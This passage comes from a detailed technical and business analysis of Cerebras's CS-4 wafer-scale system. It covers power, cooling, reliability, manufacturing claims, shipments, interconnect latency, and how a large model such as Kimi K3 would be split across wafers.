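where C is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges in an average cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Capacitance measures how much charge the wires and transistors hold per volt. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same circuits as the WSE-3, so for the same work C should be the same. If the voltage also stays the same, doubling the frequency doubles the power.

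Chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, because transistors switch more quickly at higher voltages. Power rises in proportion to the frequency and to the square of the voltage, so doubling the frequency would increase power by a factor of 2.4 with 10 percent more voltage, or 2.9 with 20 percent more. For this reason, ServeTheHome wrote at the launch that it would be impressive if Cerebras had doubled the clock speed for only twice the power.

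The available figures suggest that power roughly doubled with the clock speed, rising from 23 kW in the CS-3 to between 42 and 45 kW in the CS-4, a factor of 1.8 to 2. The increase can be slightly less than double because part of a chip's power is leakage, current that flows whether or not the transistors switch. If leakage made up 10 percent of the CS-3's power, for example, doubling the clock at constant voltage would multiply the total by 1.9. The comparison is approximate because the CS-3 figure includes pumps that are no longer in the rack and the CS-4 figure is an analysts' estimate.

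The same transistors can run twice as fast at almost the same voltage, probably because power and heat limited the CS-3 more than the transistors' own speed did. A steadier supply also helps, because engineers have to choose a clock speed at which the slowest circuit still works during the deepest voltage droop. Reducing the droop permits a faster clock without a higher nominal voltage.

Manufacturing variation could also be a factor, because some wafers need more power than others to reach a given speed. The newsletter Irrational Analysis accepts that Cerebras can make every wafer work despite defects but questions how many meet the required speed and power. It had assumed a total yield of only 20 percent in a model of the company's hardware margins, and takes the doubled clock as a sign that the share of wafers meeting those requirements has improved considerably. Another possibility is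 that Cerebras reserves its better wafers for the CS-4. The company has not published the share of wafers that qualify as a WSE-3 Turbo.

A high clock speed is useful only if the processor can maintain it, and many chips slow down when they get too hot (thermal throttling). StorageReview writes that the CS-4's power delivery allows higher sustained speeds without throttling, but this depends equally on the cooling.

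### Removing the heat

A processor turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. At 45 kW, a WSE-3 Turbo gives off about 97 watts per square centimeter, compared with roughly 50 for the wafer in a CS-3. Air cooling was already impractical for the CS-3. Xie and colleagues explain that the heat spreader of an H100 server works by evaporating a liquid, which a wick returns to the hot area. In a spreader as wide as the wafer, the wick could not return the liquid fast enough, and the spreader would dry out.

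The CS-3 uses a copper cold plate with fine channels cut into its back for the coolant. The plate's polished front presses against the silicon without being fixed to it, so the two can slide against each other as they expand at different rates. Cerebras has not described the CS-4's plates in the same detail.

Placing the converters close to the wafer makes cooling harder because they also produce heat. Electronic Design describes a demonstration by Empower Semiconductor, a maker of voltage regulators, in which 16 devices supplied close to 1,000 amperes at 0.75 V. Each device produced 5 watts of heat and removed more than 6 watts from the circuit board above it. The heat the devices produced was about 11 percent of the power they delivered. At the same ratio, converters supplying 40 kW to a wafer would add more than 4 kW of heat right beside it. The CS-3 had separate cold plates for its converters,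 and the CS-4 probably needs them even more.

#### What "water conditioning" means

Cerebras says that each backpack contains its own water-conditioning system, a term it uses only for the meter, actuator, quick-disconnect valves and sensors. The backpack controls how much water reaches the wafer. The pumps and heat exchangers are no longer in the rack, and the building circulates and cools the water.

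Each backpack needs this control because all three draw water from the same pipes. More water flows through paths with less resistance, so without adjustment one backpack could receive more than it needs and another too little. The balance also changes when a technician disconnects a backpack, and the actuators can then correct the flow through the rest.

The meter's readings of flow and temperature together show how much heat the water is removing:

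heat removed = mass of water per second × 4.19 kJ/(kg·°C) × temperature rise

If water flows through a backpack at 72 liters per minute (1.2 kg per second) and warms by 9 °C, it carries away about 45 kW. An operator can compare this with the electrical power going in. If the water suddenly warms more than usual, a channel may be blocked or a valve may not have opened fully.

Cooling problems need a fast response. If the water stopped while 45 kW of heat continued to enter, a cold plate with an assumed 5 kg of copper would warm by more than 20 °C per second. Cerebras describes an automatic shutdown for leaks and condensation but not for a loss of flow, although the flow meter would provide the reading needed to trigger one.

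Keeping water and high voltage apart gives some protection even before the sensors react. Any water that leaks at the rear of the rack meets equipment at 54.5 V or less, while the 277 V circuits are at the front. A leak could still ruin a backpack, but it is less likely to reach those circuits, which are the most dangerous part of the rack.

#### What the building has to supply

Because the rack no longer contains pumps, a data center needs coolant distribution units, which circulate water through the racks in a closed loop and transfer its heat to the building's cooling system. Most existing units could not easily serve the CS-3, which needs about 100 liters per minute for 25 kW, or 4 liters per minute per kilowatt. Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 NVL72 rack uses about 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt. A site with CS-3s therefore needs larger pumps, pipes and connectors than a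 GPU site with the same power.

In May, before the launch, Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to need 1.5 to 1.7 liters per minute per kilowatt. For a 135 kW rack, that would be about 200 to 230 liters per minute, rather than the 540 it would need at the CS-3's rate. Cerebras has not confirmed the forecast. If it is right, each wafer gets a quarter to a third less water than the CS-3's 100 liters per minute, while producing nearly twice as much heat. The water would warm by 8 to 10 °C, compared with less than 4 °C in the CS-3. To keep the silicon equally cool, Cerebras would need a more effective cold plate or colder water.

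Water temperature strongly affects a site's running costs. At Cerebras's data center in Oklahoma City, a 6,000-ton chiller plant (about 21 MW of cooling) cools water to 5 °C, and a heat exchanger then warms it to about 21 °C before it reaches the CS-3s. Nvidia's NVL72 accepts water at up to 45 °C, and outdoor air can cool water to that temperature for much of the year without chillers.

Cerebras has not published the inlet temperature for the CS-4. The condensation sensors suggest the company still expects some sites to use fairly cold water, because moisture condenses only on surfaces colder than the dew point. Pipes at 45 °C would stay dry in any normal data center. If the CS-4 does need water at around 21 °C, an operator could reuse the pumps and pipes intended for GPU racks but would still have to run chillers more often.

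The building also has to cool the air around the front of the rack, where fans remove heat from the power supplies. If the supplies lose 4 percent of the power they convert, which is plausible but assumed, a 135 kW rack puts about 5 kW into the air. This is a small part of the total, but a quarter to a half of the 10 to 20 kW that Radhakrishnan and colleagues give for an entire traditional rack.

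### Heat stress and reliability

The WSE-3 Turbo's 97 watts per square centimeter is a large increase for a Cerebras wafer but only moderately more than GPUs already dissipate. Nvidia rates its H100 at 700 watts, which would be 86 watts per square centimeter if spread over the chip's 8.14 cm², although part of that power goes to the memory beside the chip. Only operation in the field can settle Futurum's concern about thermal stress on the wafer.

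Current is a more specific worry. At nearly constant voltage, twice the power means that the fine metal wires inside the wafer carry about twice the current for which Cerebras originally specified them. A strong current gradually displaces the metal atoms, a process called electromigration, until a wire breaks or touches its neighbor. Engineers often estimate the effect with Black's equation:

median lifetime ∝ J⁻ⁿ e^(E/kT)

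Here J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E and n depend on the material. With n = 2, a common value, doubling the current reduces the lifetime to a quarter. With E = 0.9 electronvolts, a 10 °C rise at around 80 °C more than halves it again.

These factors are not enough to predict how long a WSE-3 Turbo will last, because Cerebras has not published the margins in the original design. A wire that would have lasted a hundred years could lose three-quarters of its life and still outlast the rack. But they do show why years of experience with the CS-3 are only partial evidence of how long the CS-4 will last, even though the silicon is the same.

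Repeated heating and cooling can also wear out the connections around the wafer. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree Celsius and silicon by 2.6. Across the wafer's 21.5 cm width, a temperature change of 30 °C produces a difference in expansion of about 0.09 mm, or nearly 0.05 mm at each edge if the center stays in place. In the CS-3, the sliding cold plate accommodates this difference on one face of the wafer and a flexible connector does so on the other. In the CS-4, the electrical connection has to absorb the same movement within a much shorter path while carrying up to twice the current. Cerebras has not explained how it does this.

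Several parts of the design address reliability. Lower resistance reduces the heat produced beside the wafer, and controlling the water flow to each backpack separately prevents one from overheating when another takes too much. The automatic shutdown limits the damage from a leak. The replaceable backpack shortens the interruption when a wafer fails, but it does not make the failure less likely or the replacement cheaper.

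The wafer's spare cores might also help it survive many small failures, if Cerebras can retire cores that wear out in service as it does those that are defective from the start. The company has not said whether this is possible without returning the backpack for repair. Spare cores would offer little protection against a failed converter or a blocked cold plate, because either can affect a whole region of the wafer at once.

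Cerebras's technical posts on the CS-4 give no failure rate, expected lifetime or maximum silicon temperature. The first systems were not due to ship until the third quarter of 2026. Assembly faults could appear within months of use, but electromigration and repeated thermal expansion may take years to cause failures.

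## The 50 percent cut in components and the move to production

Cerebras also designed Nexus to be easier to build. The company claims the new design has 50 percent fewer components than the old one, allowing it to manufacture and install systems faster.

### What the 50 percent counts

Cerebras says in one passage of its launch post that the CS-4 as a whole has 50 percent fewer components, but in another it gives the reduction for the backpack alone, "compared with the prior-generation system". Its product page also gives the figure for the backpack. Futurum reported the cut for the backpack, while the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported it for the whole product in *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026).

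The difference matters because a backpack, unlike a CS-3, does not include the power supplies or pumps.

The 50 percent cut could mean quite different things, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a CS-3 has 1,000 components, so a rack with two has 2,000, and the shared frame and front of a Nexus rack have 600.

| What has half as many components | Components in a CS-4 rack | Components per wafer | Reduction per wafer |
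|---|---|---|---|
| A backpack, compared with a CS-3 | 2,100 (3 × 500 + 600) | 700 | 30% |
| The CS-4's share per wafer, compared with a CS-3 | 1,500 | 500 | 50% |
| A CS-4 rack, compared with a rack of two CS-3s | 1,000 | 333 | 67% |
| A whole CS-4, compared with one CS-3 | 500 | 167 | 83% |

If the 50 percent cut refers to the backpack, the new rack in this example has slightly more components than the old one, though it also holds one more wafer. The result depends heavily on how many components are in the front of the rack. If there were 1,500 instead of 600, the CS-4 would have 1,000 components per wafer, the same as the CS-3.

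The 50 percent cut most likely refers to the backpack. The sentence about the backpack is the only one in the launch post that includes both sides of the comparison, and the product page is consistent with it. The 83 percent reduction is hard to believe because it would require Cerebras to build a three-wafer rack with half the parts of a one-wafer system.

The number of power supplies is also a reason to doubt the broader versions of the 50 percent claim, since a full rack has gone from 24 to as many as 90. Cerebras may have saved enough components elsewhere to halve the total anyway, but the added power supplies wouldn't affect a count that leaves out the front of the rack.

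Cerebras does not define "component", and neither the launch post nor the product page includes a parts list that would clarify the term. The company could be counting every screw and capacitor, or treating a finished circuit board as one item. It could also be counting types of part instead of pieces, so that the 84 voltage converters in a CS-3 would count as one component if they are all identical. Halving the number of types mainly simplifies purchasing, while halving the number of pieces mainly simplifies assembly.

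### Where the parts went

Cerebras eliminated some parts outright, such as the circuit board on the last stretch to the wafer and the separate enclosure for each system.

Cerebras combined other parts, such as the water controls and network modules, with the wafer in the backpack. This gives data center technicians fewer things to handle, but it does not by itself reduce the number of parts, because factory workers still have to assemble the valves, sensors and boards. Combining them saves parts only where they can share a housing, connector or board.

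The power supplies and pumps moved out of the individual systems. Larger pumps that serve many racks can replace the pair in every system, so a whole site probably needs fewer pumps, but the site's owner now has to buy them. When Cerebras installs a CS-4 for its own cloud service, it may still pay for the pumps, either directly or through its rent.

In a comparison between a backpack and a complete CS-3, a part moved outside the backpack lowers the count as much as a part Cerebras eliminated. The 50 percent figure is therefore a better measure of the work needed to assemble a backpack than of the hardware an installation needs.

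### From fewer parts to faster deployment

Cerebras argues that a system with fewer components should be quicker to build. Workers have less to assemble and test, and a missing part is less likely to stop the production line. If each of 1,000 parts independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being in stock, the chance that all of them are in stock is only 37 percent. With 500 parts, it rises to 61 percent.

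Xie, Shan and Chu agree that the new system is "meaningfully simpler to manufacture" than the CS-3, because the backpack has separate modules for power, cooling, I/O and the wafer. Their outside opinion supports Cerebras, but it is a judgment about the design rather than a factory measurement. Cerebras has not said how long either system takes to build.

Which parts are scarce also matters, because one missing part can stop production however few parts a rack has. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), the August filing that contains its second-quarter results, lists three things in short supply that the company does not use: HBM, 3-nanometer manufacturing and CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors together with HBM. Rooprai and Cherney, writing for Reuters that month, report that the company faced less severe shortages than other chip designers. This advantage over GPU makers comes from the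 wafer rather than the new rack, so the CS-3 had it too.

Cerebras writes that the backpack "uses 60% more automated manufacturing" than the previous system, but doesn't give a starting point. If machines did 25 percent of the work on a CS-3, a 60 percent increase would bring their share to 40 percent, and people would still do most of the work. If machines already did 60 percent, their share would rise to 96 percent, leaving hardly any manual work. Cerebras could also mean an increase of 60 percentage points, and it is unclear whether the figure refers to working hours, production steps or parts.

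Automation is most useful at high volume, because engineers have to set up and test the machines before the machines save any labor. If the front of the Nexus rack stays the same for several generations, Cerebras could spread the cost of the machines that build it over more units. But each new backpack may need new tooling, and the backpack is where Cerebras claims the gain.

Finally, Cerebras claims that deployment time falls "from days to hours". Pluggable backpacks make a saving plausible, but Cerebras has not published a timed installation or said which steps the figure covers. Plugging in three backpacks could take hours even if preparing and testing the rack took days.

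A saving of this size would matter on a large site. On 28 September, Cerebras announced plans to supply Gimlet Labs, a cloud computing startup, with hardware that can draw roughly 100 megawatts, according to *Cerebras to supply AI systems to cloud computing startup Gimlet Labs* (Cherney, 2026). If all of it were CS-4s at 135 kW each, Gimlet would receive about 740 racks. If one crew needed two working days per rack, the whole job would take 1,480 crew-days, compared with 370 at half a day per rack.

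### Cost per wafer

Halving the number of components does not halve their cost, because the most expensive ones remain. Xie, Shan and Chu expect components to cost about as much per wafer as in the CS-3. Extra power and cooling equipment raises the cost per wafer, but they think fewer parts and simpler assembly should offset much of the increase. In May, SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of a CS-3 and its memory server at $450,000. At the same cost per wafer, the components for a three-wafer CS-4 would cost about $1.35 million.

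If they are right, Cerebras gets a wafer that runs about twice as fast for the same money. It could keep its price per wafer and offer customers more speed, or raise the price and improve its margin. In the second quarter of 2026, before the CS-4, it spent $53.1 million producing hardware that brought in $82.1 million of core revenue, or about 65 cents per dollar of that revenue. Core revenue is the company's own adjusted measure. For hardware, it adds back the value of warrants (rights to buy Cerebras shares) given to customers, which accounting rules deduct from sales.

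Xie, Shan and Chu also expect a similar total cost of ownership, which includes running costs. This seems optimistic because a CS-4 uses about 20 kW more per wafer than a CS-3. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $14,000 a year per wafer, or $70,000 over five years, which is 16 percent of the CS-3's component cost. Data centers commonly charge rent by the kilowatt, so a customer who leases space would also pay more rent. The CS-4 can still be the better purchase because it produces more for the money.

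### Factories and first shipments

Cerebras plans to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. According to the August filing, it has added production lines at Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, contract manufacturers that build hardware for other companies. The filing does not specify the starting volume or which lines will build the CS-4. Capacity is an upper limit on output, so a tenfold increase may not result in ten times as many systems.

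Futurum considers the smaller parts count and automated assembly as important to investors as the doubled speed. But it sees a risk in the timing, because the three manufacturers must adopt a new design while still learning to work at much higher volume. Morgan Stanley analysts had a similar concern before the launch, calling execution "the key debate" given how much capacity Cerebras has to build and how quickly (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

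It is unclear whether Cerebras kept its promise to begin shipping the CS-4 by the end of September. Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results and earnings call, does not mention CS-4 shipments. On 13 November, Securities Times (证券时报) described the CS-4 as about to enter volume production. That rules out volume production by the end of September, but Cerebras could still have shipped some systems on time, since manufacturers often send a few early ones to customers months before volume production.

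Hardware revenue has not surged either. Core hardware revenue was about $112 million in the first quarter and $82 million in the second, according to the August filing. It was $86 million in the third, according to *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a brief report from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经. That was well above the $64.6 million analysts expected, but below the first-quarter figure, when Cerebras had only the CS-3 to sell.

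However, these figures would miss many CS-4s. When Cerebras installs a system in its own cloud, it records the system as property and earns revenue from it gradually. In the first half of 2026, its property and equipment more than doubled, from $437 million to $987 million, while its inventories fell by almost half to $33 million. Cerebras was putting far more money into equipment and buildings for its own use than into stock for sale. The first CS-4s could easily have gone to its own data centers, where they would barely affect hardware revenue.

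No customer appears to have announced a working CS-4 by early December 2026. The agreement with Gimlet Labs is a plan for future supply. Securities Times reports that Oracle will offer a service based on Cerebras's technology in 2027. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras expects revenue from a new agreement with Microsoft to begin in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already running on Cerebras hardware at 750 tokens per second before the CS-4 launch, so it is not evidence of a CS-4 installation.

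The CS-4 may not have long to reach high volume before its successor arrives. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gives early summer 2027 as Cerebras's target for the CS-5. If volume production of the CS-4 starts around the end of 2026, it will be the company's newest system for only about half a year. The contract manufacturers would then have to switch to a new backpack soon after learning to build the CS-4's. Reusing the front of the rack would reduce that change, provided the CS-5 fits it as planned.

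### The shortage of data center space

Cerebras also needs somewhere to put the racks. Deliveries are late under its largest commitment, a multi-year, $20 billion agreement with OpenAI. Reuters reports that chief executive Andrew Feldman attributed the delays on the November earnings call to industry-wide shortages of land and power, not to chip manufacturing. The OpenAI agreement is part of Cerebras's cloud business, so the shortages directly limit cloud revenue. It still more than tripled in a year, to $144.9 million in the third quarter by the company's adjusted measure.

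Feldman has an obvious interest in an explanation that does not blame the company's own product, but this one is consistent with earlier reporting. In June, The Next Web (2026) attributed pressure on Cerebras's profit margin to a shortage of buildings rather than chips.

If Feldman is right, faster manufacturing will do little for the cloud business in the short term. A rack that leaves the factory a month early earns nothing until there is a building with power and water to put it in. Faster installation helps somewhat more because it shortens the time between a site's opening and its first revenue, but the few days saved per rack are minor compared with a delay in the site itself.

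Cerebras is adding data center capacity. In August it had more than 600 MW live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November, the contracted figure was 700 MW, according to InTickers. If all of that power went to CS-4s at 135 kW each, it could run about 5,200 racks, or 15,600 wafers. The real number will be lower because cooling takes part of the power and CS-3s already occupy some of the space.

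Because the CS-4 draws more power, Cerebras also needs roughly half as many wafers to fill a given building. One megawatt can supply about 43 wafers in CS-3s, but only 22 to 24 in CS-4s. This makes the contract manufacturers' task easier and makes output per kilowatt more important than the number of systems they can build.

Production speed matters more when customers have their own buildings. Wheatley reports that Feldman told analysts long waits for GPUs give Cerebras an opening to sell hardware. Cerebras had its own backlog of $26 billion at the end of September, but much of it is for OpenAI, and Wheatley infers that other buyers do not have to wait as long. A buyer that already has power and cooling water could start using a CS-4 as soon as it arrived, so it would benefit from every week Cerebras saved in the factory.

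## Connecting wafers and spreading a large model across racks

The three wafers in a CS-4 hold a total of 132 GB. That is enough for about 264 billion weights at four bits each, with no room left for the KV cache. Kimi K3 has more than ten times as many weights. Running a model of that size requires a row of racks, and the speed of each answer depends partly on how fast data moves between wafers.

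### One accelerator or three

The CS-4's compute and bandwidth totals are three times the figures for one wafer, and data on a neighboring wafer must travel over a network link far slower than SRAM. These specifications give little support for two published descriptions of the system. ServeTheHome describes it as a rack-scale system that can operate inside a single scale-up domain, a group of processors connected so fast that software can treat them almost as one. StorageReview writes of "near-monolithic cohesion" between wafers.

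Wafers in different racks can also communicate almost as quickly as wafers in the same rack. Cerebras offers the same direct links within and between racks. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one meter of optical fiber, so a 12-meter cable, long enough to span 20 racks side by side, adds only 0.06 microseconds (µs) to a delay of about 2 µs.

For software, a CS-4 is three accelerators that share a cabinet and its power equipment. Its total off-wafer bandwidth of 7.2 Tbit/s includes traffic between the rack's own wafers, so not all of it is available for connections outside the rack. If the backpacks form a chain, with one I/O module facing each neighbor, four of the six modules serve links inside the rack, leaving 2.4 Tbit/s for external connections.

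### The Wafer I/O Module and its links

Each backpack has two Wafer I/O Modules. Xie, Shan and Chu describe the module as a card with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA serves as a network card, converting the wafer's outgoing data from Cerebras's own format to Ethernet, the standard protocol for data center networks.

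The CS-3 already worked this way. Its 12 FPGAs each had a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet connection, for a total of 1.2 Tbit/s. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same number of connections at the wafer's edge, but doubling the clock also doubles their speed, so it reaches 2.4 Tbit/s, or 0.3 TB/s. Cerebras needed a new module to handle the faster connections.

The module supports two kinds of connection, one of which is RoCE v2 (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one machine write straight into another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system in every transfer. Version 2 puts the data in ordinary internet packets, which standard switches can forward, so a wafer can exchange data with other companies' hardware. Futurum considers this essential for pairing the CS-4 with GPUs that do the prefill. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between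 two machines* (2026) points out that, in such a pairing, every answer has to wait for data to cross the network.

The other kind is the Direct Wafer Link, which joins two wafers without a switch. Xie, Shan and Chu give these latencies for moving data from one wafer to another:

- 5 µs on the CS-3, through switches
- 3 µs on the CS-4, through two layers of Arista Ethernet switches
- 2 µs on the CS-4, over a direct link

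Faster packet processing saves two of the three microseconds, and bypassing the switches saves the other. An operator who prefers a switched network, in which any wafer can reach any other, therefore still saves two microseconds.

With direct links, each wafer's neighbors are set when technicians lay the fiber. Routing data through other wafers would make the layout more flexible, but each extra wafer on the route presumably adds delay. Xie, Shan and Chu call the networking upgrade modest overall, since many competitors now quote switch latencies in nanoseconds.

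### Bandwidth inside and outside the wafer

The WSE-3 Turbo's internal network, or fabric, has a total bandwidth of 53.5 PB/s, about 178,000 times the 0.3 TB/s that can leave the wafer.

That ratio exaggerates the contrast because the internal figure adds up the bandwidth of many short connections between neighboring cores, and data crossing the wafer uses hundreds of them in turn. A fairer comparison uses the bandwidth across the middle of the wafer. If the 900,000 cores form a roughly square grid, a line through the middle cuts about 950 connections. If each core divides its share of the 53.5 PB/s equally among four neighbors, each connection carries about 15 GB/s, and the 950 together carry about 14 TB/s. On this rough estimate, the fabric can move data across the wafer about 47 times as fast as the I/O modules can move it out.

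According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras and the photonics company Ranovus are developing a second wafer with optical connections to get around the limit. They report that Cerebras plans to bond it to the processor so that data can leave through the surface instead of the edges. But Cerebras wants the optical wafer for scientific computing and maintains that language models do not need more off-wafer bandwidth. Whether they do depends on how the operator divides the model.

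The weights, at least, have to stay in the wafers' SRAM. A WSE-3 Turbo could read all of its SRAM in about 1 µs at full bandwidth, but refilling it from outside takes about 144,000 times as long. According to Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. At four bits each, those weights take up 52 GB. A wafer that had to fetch them through its I/O modules for every token would produce fewer than six tokens per second.

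Each wafer therefore keeps a fixed part of the model. On GPUs, operators often divide every layer among several processors. In one method, tensor parallelism, each processor holds a slice of the layer's weights, and the processors then combine their partial results. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used program for running language models, describes a basic version that does this twice per layer. For Kimi K3's 93 layers, that makes 186 exchanges per token. Even if each exchange took only 2 µs, which is optimistic among many wafers, together they would add 372 µs per token.

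Expert parallelism is the other common method. In Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and a router selects 16 of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts a layer's experts on different processors, but the token's data then has to travel to the selected experts and the results back.

Xie, Shan and Chu argue that the CS-4's links rule out spreading experts across wafers. Sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results is very sensitive to delay, and 3 µs is a long delay to repeat in every layer. The load is also uneven, so when many tokens need experts on the same wafer, the other wafers have to wait for it. Given these problems and the limited bandwidth, they conclude that pipeline parallelism is "the only viable solution".

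Cerebras replies that it doesn't need to split layers. Chieng points out that a layer of Kimi K3 takes up about 16 GB and fits on a wafer with room to spare. The heavy traffic within a layer then stays on the fabric, and only activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, have to move to another wafer. According to its announcement of the service, Cerebras used the same approach to run the one-trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 on the CS-3. Xie, Shan and Chu describe the same layout, but they see it as the only one the links permit, while Cerebras considers the links good enough with this layout.

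The size of the activations mostly supports Cerebras. For each token, a layer of Kimi K3 produces a list of 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 14 KB, which crosses a 0.3 TB/s link in 0.05 µs, so the 2 µs latency matters much more than the bandwidth. However, Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals, which let a layer draw on the results of much earlier layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts up to nine such lists. A wafer near the end of the model may have to receive all nine, or 129 KB, which takes 0.43 µs. For eight requests at once, it takes 3.4 µs, which is longer than the latency. The links are fast enough for a few requests at a time, but bandwidth starts to matter as more requests are sent together.

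### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

In October 2026, Chieng published a worked example of how many WSE-3 Turbos Kimi K3 would need. It starts with the size of a layer:

3 trillion weights × 4 bits = 1.5 TB

1.5 TB ÷ 93 layers ≈ 16 GB per layer

Kimi K3's model card gives 2.8 trillion weights rather than 3 trillion, but the result is nearly the same because the model's four-bit format, MXFP4, also stores a shared scale factor for every 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB.

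The next step depends on the type of layer. Kimi K3 has 24 full-attention layers, which use every earlier token and so need a KV cache that grows with the conversation. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. Chieng calls the full-attention layers "dense", but the model card uses that word for the model's one layer without experts.

Two linear-attention layers fit on one wafer and take up 32 of its 44 GB. Each dense layer gets a wafer to itself, so that 28 GB remains for the cache:

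69 linear-attention layers ÷ 2 per wafer → 35 wafers

24 dense layers ÷ 1 per wafer → 24 wafers

Total: 59 wafers

By coincidence, 35 is also the minimum number of wafers that can hold the weights alone. Keeping layers whole and leaving room for the cache raises the number needed by about 70 percent.

At three wafers per rack, 59 wafers need 20 racks, with one position left over. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that each rack draws 125 to 135 kW, so the 20 racks would draw 2.5 to 2.7 MW. If a CS-4's components cost about $1.35 million, the parts in the 20 racks cost about $27 million. These figures are for one copy of the model and exclude the pumps and chillers, the network switches and any separate hardware for prefill.

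#### The time spent on links

To produce one token, the activations pass through all 59 wafers, and the finished token then returns to the first wafer so that work on the next token can begin. The 59 hops take 2 µs each, or 118 µs in total.

At 1,000 tokens per second, the system has 1,000 µs for each token, and at 2,000 tokens per second it has 500 µs. The link delay uses up these shares of the time:

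| Connection | Delay per hop | Delay per token | Share at 1,000 tokens/s | Share at 2,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-4, direct links | 2 µs | 118 µs | 12% | 24% |
| CS-4, through switches | 3 µs | 177 µs | 18% | 35% |
| CS-3, through switches | 5 µs | 295 µs | 30% | 59% |

With direct links, the wafers have 882 µs left for computing at the lower speed and 382 µs at the higher one, or about 9.5 and 4.1 µs per layer. The faster links help little at 200 tokens per second but a great deal at 2,000. Without them, doubling the clock speed would have yielded much less than double the token speed on a model of this size.

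Xie, Shan and Chu expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, or about 250 µs per token. For Kimi K3 in this layout, the links would take almost half of that time, leaving 1.4 µs per layer. The forecast therefore looks too high for Kimi K3 unless the system produces more than one token per pass.

Chieng gives 2 µs per hop for RDMA over Ethernet, whereas Xie, Shan and Chu give 2 µs only for direct links. The two figures agree if the direct links also carry Ethernet traffic. If Chieng's connections go through switches, the 3 µs row of the table fits better.

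The order of the layers complicates the example further. According to the configuration on SemiAnalysis's inference dashboard, the model has dense layers at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus one at 93. The linear-attention layers therefore come in groups of three, which do not divide into pairs. To use only 59 wafers, Cerebras would have to put leftover layers from two groups on one wafer, and every token would visit that wafer twice. The path would then have 70 hops and take 140 µs.

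It could also put each leftover layer on the same wafer as the dense layer that follows it. The model would then fit on 47 wafers, or 16 racks, but most of the dense layers would have only 12 GB for their cache instead of 28. Chieng presents the example as an illustration and notes that Cerebras uses much finer divisions in production, so the actual layout probably differs from all of these layouts.

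### Keeping the pipeline full

A pipeline is inefficient with only one user, because a single request occupies one wafer at a time and leaves the other 58 idle. Each wafer would be in use less than 2 percent of the time.

Cerebras avoids this by running many requests at once. While the third wafer works on a token for request A, the second works on one for request B and the first on one for request C. This keeps the wafers busy but doesn't speed up any individual user's answer. At 1,000 tokens per second per user, each token spends 882 µs on the wafers and 118 µs on the links. If every wafer takes equally long, it takes about 67 requests to keep all 59 wafers busy. Together, these users would receive about 67,000 tokens per second.

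Each wafer can also process a small group of requests together, which Chieng calls a micro-batch. The number of requests in progress is then roughly the number of stages times the micro-batch size. Larger micro-batches increase total output but slow the output for each user, because every stage takes longer.

Sharing weights accounts for less of the benefit of grouping tokens in a mixture-of-experts model than in an ordinary one. Eight tokens require 128 expert selections in each layer of Kimi K3, and if the selections are random, about 120 of the experts are different. A GPU would have to fetch the weights for nearly all of them separately. On a wafer, the weights are already beside the cores, and different cores can work on different experts at the same time.

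Xie and colleagues object that filling a long pipeline "goes against the entire ethos of the wafer", which is to run very fast with few users. In their examples, a model on 4 wafers needs about 4 groups of requests in progress, and one on 16 wafers needs about 16. The objection matters less for a public service with thousands of simultaneous users, which can easily find 67 requests. A company that buys 20 racks for its own staff might not have that many, especially at night, and would then be paying for wafers that are mostly idle.

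### How the KV cache limits the number of users

Memory limits how many requests an operator can add. Each request needs its own KV cache on every wafer that holds a dense layer, and in Chieng's layout those wafers have 28 GB free.

Kimi K3's cache is compact. SGLang, another program for running language models, puts it at 27 KB per token across all 24 dense layers, at 16 bits per number. Chieng assumes an 8-bit cache, which halves this, so each dense layer needs 576 bytes per token. A request with 256k tokens, the average length Chieng assumes, then takes up about 151 MB on each of the 24 wafers:

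28 GB ÷ 151 MB ≈ 185 requests

The result changes greatly with the length of the requests.

| Tokens per request | Cache on each dense-layer wafer | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 96,300 | 55 MB | about 500 |
| 256k (262,144) | 151 MB | about 185 |
| 1 million (1,048,576) | 604 MB | about 46 |

The first row is the median that Xie and colleagues found in about 432,000 requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Nearly half of the requests were longer than 128,000 tokens, then the maximum on Cerebras's public service. Cerebras had planned for an average of 64,000 tokens, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the company having offered only models with short context limits. By October, Chieng was assuming four times that figure.

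In the last row, every user fills Kimi K3's one-million-token limit, and the cache has room for only 46 requests, too few to occupy 59 wafers. The operator would have to spread the model over more wafers to fit more cache, but the longer pipeline would need more requests to fill it. Xie, Shan and Chu expect customers such as OpenAI to avoid this expense by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to 256k tokens on Cerebras hardware, although the model can handle a million.

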